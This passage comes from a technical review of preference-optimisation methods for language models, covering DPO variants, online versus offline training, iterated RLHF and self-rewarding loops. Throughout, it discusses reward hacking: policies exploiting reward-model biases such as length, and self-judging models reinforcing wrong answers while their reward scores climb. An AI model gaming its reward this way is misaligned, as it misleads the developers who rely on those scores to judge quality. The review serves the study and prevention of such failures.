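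These results describe the lowest possible loss, and real training stops well short of it. The assumption about the data is fairly realistic, though, because most datasets have only one or a few labels for each pair. Fisch and colleagues also study a model that ignores word order. In that model, probability moves from the chosen response towards strings that repeat its most distinctive word, and it moves faster when the two responses are similar.

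### How well the implicit reward judges new responses

Moving probability to unseen responses does no harm if those responses are good. The outcome depends on how well the implicit reward generalises, and DPO seems to be at a disadvantage here. Fisch and colleagues cite two comparisons from 2024 in which explicit reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit reward and generalised better, but don't explain the gap.

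One possible explanation follows from the formula. If $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of a response and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, the implicit reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The implicit reward is closely tied to wording because it is a sum of changes in the probability of particular tokens. Suppose that training favours "The bridge closed in May" over "The bridge closed in June". The paraphrase "It has been shut since May" gets a high implicit reward only if training also made that sequence of words more probable. An explicit reward model instead computes one score from its internal representation of the whole response, where the two sentences about May may lie close together. If this explanation is right, the gap between the two kinds of reward should be widest on paraphrases, though this is an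 inference from the formula rather than a measured result.

The sum may also favour longer responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that length predicted the implicit reward of a model's own responses much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. They suspect that a model with little capacity relies on simple features. But some of the correlation may arise because longer responses add more terms to the sum, and each term is positive on average for the policy's own responses.

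### Copying an explicit reward model

The remedy that Fisch and colleagues propose is to bring the reward model back without bringing back reinforcement learning. They train an explicit reward model $r$ on the preference pairs, then train the policy to reproduce its margins:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)+\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

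They call this *reward-model distillation*. The reward model's margins are finite, so infinite ratios no longer minimise the loss. The pairs don't need human labels, so developers can include responses such as C. If the pairs cover every possible response, the best policy under this loss is also the best policy for the usual reward objective with a KL penalty. But if the data contain only A and B, the two policies in the table still tie, because this loss also depends only on the ratio of A to B.

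A second idea, *pessimism*, helps to break such ties. It means training the policy to do well compared with the reference policy even under the least favourable of several plausible reward models. Fisch and colleagues show that adding the penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, which reverses the usual order of the two policies, approximates this goal. The penalty averages over the reference policy's responses, so it penalises a policy that gives low probability to responses the reference often produces. In the example, it is about 1.3 nats for the first policy and 3.5 for the second.

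Experiments on Reddit summaries compared these methods, using a reward model as the gold signal to relabel the data. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. When it won half the time or less, every method with distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the best results generally came from an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. Pessimism without distillation brought no benefit over the distilled methods.

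The design of the test partly explains the ensemble's success, because the team knew that length was the problem and built reward models that disagreed about it. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. On a dataset of helpfulness preferences without an added bias, the five-model method beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%, while distillation from one reward model tied with DPO.

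The experiment also provides little evidence about the decline itself, because Fisch and colleagues used validation data to select each method's settings and checkpoint, and so compared the methods near their best. Distillation performed better with misleading data, but it is unclear whether it delays the point at which quality begins to fall.

### A penalty that grows faster

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep DPO's single training step and change the penalty. They argue that KL divergence is too lenient towards responses that are rare under the reference policy. Write $z$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$, and their method, *chi-squared preference optimisation* (χPO), replaces it with

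$$\beta\,(z + \log z)$$

and clips extreme margins. The new term corresponds to adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which, up to constants, is the average of $z$ over the policy's own responses.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a rare response up to $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times more probable than under the reference. Under the combined penalty, the limit is $1 + 1/\beta = 21$ times.

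The chi-squared divergence also measures how far a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let $e(y)$ be the error on a response and $C^\pi$ the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the responses of a policy $\pi$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

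If the new policy always writes a response that the reference policy writes half the time, $C^\pi$ is 2. If the reference policy writes it once in a thousand times, $C^\pi$ is 1,000, and the error bound is about 22 times larger. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$ and $n$ preference pairs, χPO falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is that policy's coefficient. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

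A small example shows the difference between DPO and χPO. Suppose the reference policy writes a safe response worth 0.5 half the time, and two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, once in 2,000 times each. The rest of the time it writes something worthless. In 1,000 pairs sampled from this policy, there is a chance of about 14% that neither rare response appears. The data then don't show which of the two is valuable, and the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does and $\beta$ is 0.05, the ideal DPO policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. With the same wrong reward, χPO gives the safe response more than 99% of the time.

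A larger $\beta$ prevents the failure in this example. At $\beta = 0.15$, DPO would give the safe response about 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every $\beta$. Their guarantee also holds only if the preference pairs come from the reference policy and the model can represent the ideal policy, and its constant grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities that developers don't know.

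*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem that a stronger penalty can't fix. Suppose the reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. The paper proves, under mild assumptions about the data, that any DPO-type method that improves the policy on the poor prompts must also move it away from the ideal on the good ones. When the policy equals the reference, every margin is zero, and moving the policy can nearly always lower the loss, even where no improvement is possible. The result covers DPO, IPO and variants with other divergences, and χPO without clipping also fits the definition. The theorem doesn't establish how large the damage is, so it could be negligible in practice.

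### Pairs too rare to trust

Developers often train on preference pairs collected from other models, which violates χPO's condition on the source of the data. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) distinguishes two ways sparse data can then mislead training.

DPO can over-optimise when a response appears in only one comparison, because a poor response can win by chance and a good one can lose. Suppose a response with a true reward of 0 is compared once, against a response with a reward of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it wins 27% of the time. If it wins, DPO raises its probability, even when the better response has won many other comparisons. In the opposite case, the initial model may already give high probability to an excellent response that loses its only comparison. Training then lowers that response's probability and makes a good model worse.

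Rashidinejad and Tian construct cases with three possible responses in which each failure occurs with a probability of at least 10% under DPO, IPO and χPO. For χPO, and for IPO in the second failure, this holds within a stated range of settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss in quality exceeds 0.15 in the first failure and 0.1 in the second. Staying close to the initial model doesn't prevent the first failure, because a response can be common under that model and still rare in the data. These cases also avoid a weakness of the four-response example above, which requires the policy to change its scores for responses that never appear in the data. Gradient training wouldn't change those scores if each response had a separate one.

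The POWER-DL method has a separate part for each failure. To counter lucky poor responses, it drops the reference policy from the loss, divides each log probability by the response's length, and adds a term that directly raises the probability of chosen responses. A good response gets this bonus for each of the many comparisons it wins, while a lucky poor response gets it only once. In the three-response case, this is enough to recover the best policy once the dataset is large enough for the bonus, but it does not help against the second failure.

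To protect good responses that lose comparisons by chance, POWER-DL adds *dynamic labels*. Each pair's label starts at its recorded value and drifts towards a neutral value, at which the pair no longer changes the model. Frequent pairs change the model before their labels drift far, but rare pairs change it so slowly that their labels become neutral first, leaving the model near its starting point on those pairs. The proof assumes that each response has its own score, and it depends on how often each pair occurs. Nearly every pair in a text dataset is unique, so the proof applies there only if similar pairs affect the network as repeats of the same pair would.

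Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo, gave these win rates after correction for length:

| Source of the preference pairs | DPO | χPO | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing HelpSteer2 data (about 7,000 pairs) | 18.5% | 11.1% | 31.5% |
| Existing UltraFeedback data (about 61,000 pairs) | 22.5% | 13.2% | 27.0% |
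| Initial model's answers to HelpSteer2 prompts | 40.9% | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| Initial model's answers to UltraFeedback prompts | 44.2% | 44.3% | 49.0% |

χPO fell well behind DPO on existing data and matched or slightly beat it when the pairs came from the initial model, which is the setting its guarantee assumes. That pattern fits the theory, but the lower two rows also started from a stronger model, and the figures for χPO come from the developers of a competing method.

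POWER-DL scored highest in every row, and dynamic labels accounted for two to four points of its score. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a model as judge, χPO beat it in the third setting, 35.8% to 34.8%. Some of POWER-DL's advantage over DPO may come from dividing by length, since SimPO, an earlier method that does the same, also beat DPO in three of the four rows. POWER-DL often produces better finished models, but without scores from successive checkpoints, we can't tell whether its quality would also hold up under longer training.

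## Is it riskier to generate training data online or to use a fixed dataset?

The DPO runs described so far used pairs collected before training. Online training samples new responses from the policy throughout training. At a given distance from the starting policy, this usually produces better responses than training on a fixed dataset. It becomes risky when the labeller stays the same while the policy moves towards responses that the labeller labels inaccurately.

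### Two choices behind one word

"Online" can describe the responses, the labeller or both:

| | Labeller stays frozen | Labeller learns from new judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Responses stay fixed | DPO on a stored dataset | Relabelling a stored dataset with a newer reward model |
| Policy writes fresh responses | Reinforcement learning or online DPO against one reward model | Repeated rounds of new responses, new labels and a retrained reward model |

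If the summariser that pads is trained on a stored dataset, training may shift probability to padded summaries that nobody compared, and no label will correct this. If it writes fresh summaries for a frozen reward model, the model scores the padded ones, but too highly, so training makes them more common. If people also judge the fresh summaries, they mark the padded ones down, and a reward model retrained on those judgements stops rewarding the padding. Relabelling the stored dataset could correct old mistakes, but it would not cover summaries that only the new policy writes.

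A frozen labeller does no harm if it judges every response correctly. A program that checks the answer to a sum nearly meets this standard. Updating the labeller helps only if it gains new information. A policy that labels its own responses changes with every update but receives no outside judgement. The next section examines this case.

### Why fresh responses help

A frozen reward model contains no information about preferences beyond the pairs it learned from. If DPO trains on the same pairs, it isn't obvious why sampling fresh responses should help. Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), base their answer on *coverage*, which is how well the data represent the responses that a trained policy might produce. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

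$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy, prompt and response. They prove that without global coverage, DPO can fail even when its implicit reward is almost exactly right on everything the reference policy writes.

Suppose the reference policy writes responses A and B each half the time and never writes C. A and B are equally good, so the ideal policy is the same as the reference. Suppose also that DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low on both A and B. With $\beta = 0.1$, this error multiplies their probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. The other 9.5% of the probability has to go to C, which the data don't cover, and the KL divergence becomes infinite because the reference never writes C.

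The infinity overstates the practical danger. If rewards are bounded, giving C 9.5% of the probability can only lower the expected reward by a limited amount. A real language model also gives every string some probability, so global coverage technically holds. But the bound on DPO's shortfall is proportional to the coverage constant, which is so large that the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

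Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs less coverage, because the penalty is an average over the policy's own fresh responses. Once the policy starts to write C, the penalty rises. Suppose the learned reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the best policy must gain at least as much reward as it pays in penalty:

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \;\le\; 2R$$

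With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy lies within 20 nats of the reference, so the data only have to cover policies within that distance. This coverage can still be hard to achieve because, as Song and colleagues note, a policy with a modest KL divergence can make individual responses vastly more probable. Without a penalty, there is no such bound. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most of their reinforcement-learning runs, and their policies over-optimised on fresh responses.

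In this argument, the fresh responses limit drift without labels. Song and colleagues tested the idea with *hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO), which applies DPO's loss to stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from unlabelled fresh responses. They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries, with three runs per setting. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a higher GPT-4 win rate than DPO (50.5% against 44.4%) and a lower KL divergence (49 nats against 69). The pattern was similar for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

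These figures compare finished runs, so stopping DPO earlier might have produced some of the same gain. HyPO also scored lower than reinforcement learning did in earlier work. Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better, a possibility their coverage theory does not include.

### The same preference data, online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled four public preference datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline runs applied the IPO loss to the relabelled pairs. The online runs first trained a proxy preference model on those pairs, then applied the same loss to fresh pairs labelled by the frozen proxy. The policy and the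 proxy each had 770 million parameters.

The online runs therefore had no extra gold labels, and the proxy's labels were less accurate than those in the offline dataset. The team also tried several learning rates, training lengths and regularisation strengths offline, but only one configuration online. Both differences should have favoured the offline runs.

Even so, the online runs generally had a higher gold win rate at the same KL divergence, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was clearest for summarisation and helpfulness. Quality rose and then fell in both kinds of run, so fresh responses improved the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation.

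Better coverage alone did not explain the difference. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair that an online run had generated, along with its proxy label. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on them in random order did little better than training on the original offline dataset, except on general chat, where it came close to the online result.

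This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the coverage explanation. One possible reason is that the saved pairs record a different policy's mistakes, so they don't correct the policy in training if it drifts towards other responses. Song and colleagues' argument about the KL penalty likewise depends on responses from the current policy, which a shuffled dataset doesn't provide. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

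The order of the data also mattered more with some losses than with others. When Tang and colleagues used a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the better response in each pair, shuffled data gave about the same trade-off as online training. The gap between shuffled and online data was also smaller for larger policies on two of three tasks. Fresh responses may therefore matter most when training also lowers the probability of rejected responses, as DPO and IPO do, though the experiments don't isolate that cause.

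For a fixed dataset, how close the responses are to the starting model seems to matter more than how good they are. Tang and colleagues took pairs of responses from a high-win-rate policy that had finished online training, then labelled them with the gold model. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

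### When responses need to be fresh, and how fresh

Fresh responses are most useful when good responses are rare under the reference policy. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two artificial rewards. One gave higher scores to shorter responses, so the best responses were rare at the start. The other favoured responses of about average length, which the reference policy already wrote often. A fixed reward model, trained on preference pairs, labelled the responses.

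The team varied how many responses the policy generated at a time, from 64 to 256, while keeping each update at 64. With larger batches, later updates used older responses. Smaller batches reached a high gold reward sooner when shorter responses earned more reward, but batch size made little difference when responses of average length earned the most. In a third test, they skewed the preference data towards much shorter responses than the reference policy wrote, and fresher data again gave faster and better learning. Fresher responses also led to higher gold reward for a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the general instructions in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated preferences.

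The length test favours a frozen labeller because "shorter is better" stays true even for responses shorter than any in the training data, whereas a rule that rewards longer summaries eventually fails. Tajwar and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that fresh responses can speed up learning, but little evidence about whether they delay the decline.

Responses don't have to come from the latest policy at every step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models and varied how often they copied the policy's latest parameters to the model that generated responses. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses. Every run on a given task used the same labeller. For mathematics, this was a program that compared answers, and for ordinary user requests it was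 Athene, a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model.

| DPO training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| New parameters every 100 steps | 58.9% | not reported | not reported |
| New parameters every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| New parameters every 5 steps | not reported | 58.5% | 49.8% |
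| New parameters every step | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4% |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and GPT-4o judged the other two benchmarks. (One table in the paper appears to swap two column headings. The figures here follow the arrangement that agrees with the paper's other table.)

For mathematics, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating continuously. For user requests, that interval made training unstable, but updating every 5 or 10 steps captured most of the gain. On Arena-Hard, the 10-step model scored below the fully online model when GPT-4o was the judge, but almost level with it under another GPT-4 judge. Tang and colleagues similarly found that a small amount of shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling reduced quality. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from responses fairly close to the current policy.

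### What a frozen labeller misses

Training on user requests in the same experiment also showed the risk. Response lengths generally grew during online and semi-online training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to exploitation of the reward model's bias towards long answers. To counter this, they chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward. The benchmark scores in the table therefore come from models already screened for one known kind of reward hacking, and developers can't screen in this way for a bias they haven't noticed.

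Online DPO on user requests, using the Athene reward model, also lowered the model's mathematics accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on a mix of user requests and mathematics problems whose answers were checked by a program raised it to 57.3%, with a slightly higher AlpacaEval score than training on user requests alone. The mixed run used many more prompts, which may account for some of that improvement. The paper gives no mathematics score for offline training on user requests, so generating responses online may not have caused the drop.

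Tang and colleagues found that as the online policy moved away from the original data, the frozen proxy used to label new pairs agreed with the gold model less and less often. They think this partly explains the eventual fall in quality.

Long online runs are more likely to trigger a labeller's errors, partly because they generate more responses. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one in every 100,000 responses from the starting policy. If it labels a stored dataset of 10,000 pairs, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20,000 responses is badly overrated. An online run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, the size that Tang and colleagues used, generates 256,000 responses. Even if the policy never changed, we would expect two or three of these to be badly overrated. In practice, training on each one makes the policy more likely to write similar responses, so later batches contain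 more of them.

How fast this happens depends on the quality of the labels. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, both verifiers graded newly generated answers, but the share of wrongly credited criteria rose during training only with the weaker verifier. An online run with a poor labeller may therefore do worse than its better coverage would suggest.

Online training can have problems even when the labels are accurate. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell sharply under both online and semi-online training. Some runs also collapsed to very short answers and lost accuracy, particularly when the reference policy stayed fixed and training was fast. The program that checked the answers still graded them correctly, so these failures are better described as unstable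 training than as over-optimisation of a faulty proxy.

### Retraining the labeller between rounds

If the risk comes from a labeller that isn't updated as the policy changes, the obvious fix is to retrain it on the policy's new responses. *Iterated RLHF* does this in rounds, with each new policy supplying the response pairs used to train the next reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured over-optimisation across four such rounds.

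Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs in place of people, covering 1,000 instructions in each round. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters in the main runs and 160 million in additional ones. In each round, they trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty and measured its gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one, which they ran with four.

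In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score at similar distances, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every design still showed some over-optimisation after four.

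The average scores also don't show all of the mismatch. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after scaling each to the same mean and variance. The two distributions diverged again late in every round, as the policy moved far from its starting point, and they diverged fastest in the first round.

#### Which preference data to keep

By the fourth round, developers have four sets of preference pairs. Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on all of them, on the newest set alone, and on a sample from all four that was no larger than one set. They restarted the policy from the original model each time. Training on all the sets worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The sample did slightly better than the newest set alone.

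Pooling also gave the fourth reward model about four times as many pairs as the first, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more pairs reduce over-optimisation. The paper doesn't include a reward model trained on the same number of pairs as the fourth, all from the original policy, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from quantity alone.

The runs with only the newest pairs help to separate the two explanations, because in every round their reward model trained on the same number of pairs and their policy restarted from the same place. These runs, which had only four seeds, still did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so new labels on the policy's later responses must have helped. Pooling did better than sampling even though both use pairs from all four rounds, which suggests that having more pairs also helped.

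Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old pairs. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging either the scores or the parameters of all the reward models so far did no better than using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and using the lowest score from any model each nearly matched pooled data by the fourth round.

#### Where to restart the policy

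A better reward model did not reliably repair a policy that had already over-optimised. Wolf and colleagues compared starting each round from the original model, from the previous round's final policy, and from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final parameters.

Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the last round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same pair-sampling method, policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round. Mixing parameters steadily improved results on average, but the seeds that had over-optimised most severely did not recover.

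Wolf and colleagues attribute the failed recovery to falling entropy. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy generates, so if a damaged policy almost always produces the same kind of answer, even an accurate reward model has few better answers to reinforce. Restarting avoids this problem but discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

These results come from small models and from a gold model that labels consistently. Human labellers may become less reliable as responses improve, as the falling agreement rates reported by Stiennon and colleagues suggest, so retraining might bring smaller gains in practice. Further rounds of retraining might also fail to converge. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change to a reward model can lead reinforcement learning to a very different policy, which breaks a condition of the relevant convergence theorem. Wolf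 and colleagues' new pairs were ordinary samples from the policy. The later section on making reward models harder to exploit covers a different approach, which is to search deliberately for responses that fool the reward model.

### Does cautious offline training protect the online stage?

Developers can also train on stored pairs first and continue online afterwards. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cautious offline stage, with a large $\beta$ that keeps the policy close to the reference, provides a riskier starting point for online training, although it might seem safer.

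They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of $\beta$. They then trained each resulting policy online on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with rewards from three learned reward models, and used exact-answer accuracy as the gold signal. To measure reward hacking, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and added up the positive differences over the run.

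| Offline $\beta$ | Cumulative gap | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a large $\beta$ lowers the policy's entropy, making its responses less varied. In their account, the reward models disagree more about these responses, and online training exploits the disagreement. Neither the experiment nor the theory supports this account well.

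The cumulative gap rises with $\beta$, but three conditions are too few for the claimed significance of $p < 0.05$. Three values can appear in six orders, and two of those, steadily rising and steadily falling, give a perfect correlation. An exact two-sided test therefore gives $p = 1/3$. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they need more values of $\beta$ to establish the shape of the relationship, but three are also too few to establish its direction.

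The online stage also differed between the three policies. Its penalty for drift was proportional to the offline $\beta$, so at equal drift the most conservative policy's penalty was nearly eight times as strong as the least conservative policy's. A stronger penalty should normally reduce reward hacking, so this difference doesn't readily explain the result. But because of it, the experiment can't show that offline training alone caused the result.

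The entropy measurements give little support to the proposed mechanism. All three policies began online training with an entropy of about 0.81 to 0.82. Entropy then rose slightly for the most conservative policy and fell slightly for the least conservative one.

The accompanying proof appears to reverse the effect of $\beta$. The ideal DPO policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so a larger $\beta$ weakens the influence of reward. Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At $\beta = 0.310$, the ideal policy picks the better response 96% of the time and has an entropy of 0.16 nats. At $\beta = 2.379$, it does so 60% of the time and has an entropy of 0.67 nats. Conservative training has raised the entropy here. The paper's own derivation also concludes that entropy does not fall as $\beta$ grows, although the proposition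 it is meant to prove states that entropy does not rise. (With an uneven reference policy, entropy can move in either direction.)

Sahoo and colleagues measure hacking by the gap between normalised proxy reward and normalised accuracy, which reached about minus three million in the run with the smallest $\beta$. They interpret negative gaps as overestimation by the proxy, but by their definition a negative gap means that accuracy grew more than the proxy reward, each relative to its starting value.

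A starting accuracy of zero would explain the huge number. The formula would then divide later accuracy by a constant of about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, added to avoid division by zero, so an accuracy of 36% would appear as three million. Because the cumulative measure ignores negative gaps, this division could also have given the least conservative policy a low total however its proxy reward changed. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and checking it would require the raw accuracies.

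The claim that cautious offline training makes later reward hacking worse is best treated as a hypothesis for now. A fair test would give every policy the same online penalty, repeat each condition with several seeds, and report accuracy and proxy reward without dividing by their starting values.

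## What happens when a model supplies its own preference labels?

The model's answers usually improve at first, because a model can often identify a better answer than it typically writes. With longer training, its labels increasingly reinforce its existing biases. The scores it gives its own answers can then keep rising while accuracy falls, and a mistake that the model both makes and labels as preferable may persist through every round of training.

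### The self-rewarding loop

The best-known version of the loop comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each round of self-labelled training then had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model samples four answers to each prompt.
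3. The same model grades every answer out of 5, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times and averages the grades.
4. The answer with the highest grade becomes the chosen response and the one with the lowest grade becomes the rejected response. Ties drop out.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

The model's best and worst answers grow more alike as it improves. The later section on changing the difficulty of negatives covers this narrowing gap and Temporal Self-Rewarding, a method meant to widen it.

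Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks similar but involves no self-judgement. The chosen response is always a human-written answer, and the rejected one is the latest model's own attempt. This training makes the model less likely to repeat misconceptions that the human writers don't share, but also less likely to give answers that are better than the human ones. Yuan and colleagues point out that SPIN needs a human answer for every prompt and can't improve the model beyond the level of those answers.

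Other methods skip the written grades. With a *majority-vote reward*, the model answers a question many times and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. With a *confidence reward*, an answer earns more when the model finds its own words more probable. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which the reward is the log of the answer's probability under the current model. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the ideal policy, with the current model as the reference, gives

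$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%. This sharpens the model's preferences without adding any new information about the question.

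### A wrong sum that wins the vote

Suppose a model has to add 27, 48 and 36. The correct total is 111, but the model often carries 1 instead of 2 from the units column and gets 101. It answers 101 in 50% of samples, 111 in 40% and something else in 10%. We sample enough answers that 101 always wins the vote.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what the ideal update does to the majority answer. If its probability is $p$ before the update, it becomes

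$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, and the latest policy serving as the reference in each round, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | 101 (wrong) | 111 (correct) | Other answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.95 |

The reward nearly doubles while accuracy falls from 40% to 4%. If 111 had been the answer with a 50% share, the same calculation would have raised accuracy to 95% with identical rewards, so a developer who sees only the reward can't tell the two cases apart.

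He et al. prove that if the same answer keeps winning the majority vote and every update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

Written grades have the same problem, since a model that wrote the flawed proof from the first section may also give it full marks. An independent judge may miss the flaw too, but we have no particular reason to expect it to miss the same flaws as the writer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, report that a language model's ability to judge answers is closely related to its own reasoning ability, especially in mathematics and coding. That relation holds between models, but if it also holds across problems for a single model, the model's grades will be least reliable on the problems where it most needs correction.

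The judge also changes with the policy. A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score throughout training, so its scores are at least comparable over time. In a self-rewarding loop, a rise in the average grade could mean the answers have improved or the grading has become more lenient.

Shared errors can cause problems even when no parameters change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues used the same underlying language model as both writer and judge, with the writer revising essays in response to the judge's grades and comments. The grades drifted from human judgements over repeated revisions. The severity of the drift depended on model size and on how much of the conversation the writer and judge shared.

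### What the first experiments found

Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations of training. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on human data, so only the second and third used preference pairs the model had labelled itself. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.9% after the first iteration, 15.4% after the second and 20.4% after the third. Blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models, though the researchers judged these themselves.

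The average answer length also grew, from 1,092 to 1,552 in the first self-labelled round (up 42%) and to 2,552 in the second (up 64%). The paper gives no unit for these lengths. These win rates were not corrected for length, and Yuan and colleagues accept that length may have contributed to them. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-labelled rounds.

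The model also seemed to become a better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then to 81.7%. But the test pairs came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by people, so the test didn't measure how well the model judged the longer answers it had learned to write. Agreement also depended heavily on the wording of the grading instructions. Before any training as a judge, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs under one set of instructions and 26.6% under another.

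Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2, a model from a different company, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when each round should stop, so the model being trained didn't supply every judgment either. They call their results preliminary and leave open whether reward hacking would appear in a longer run.

### When the reward and the accuracy part

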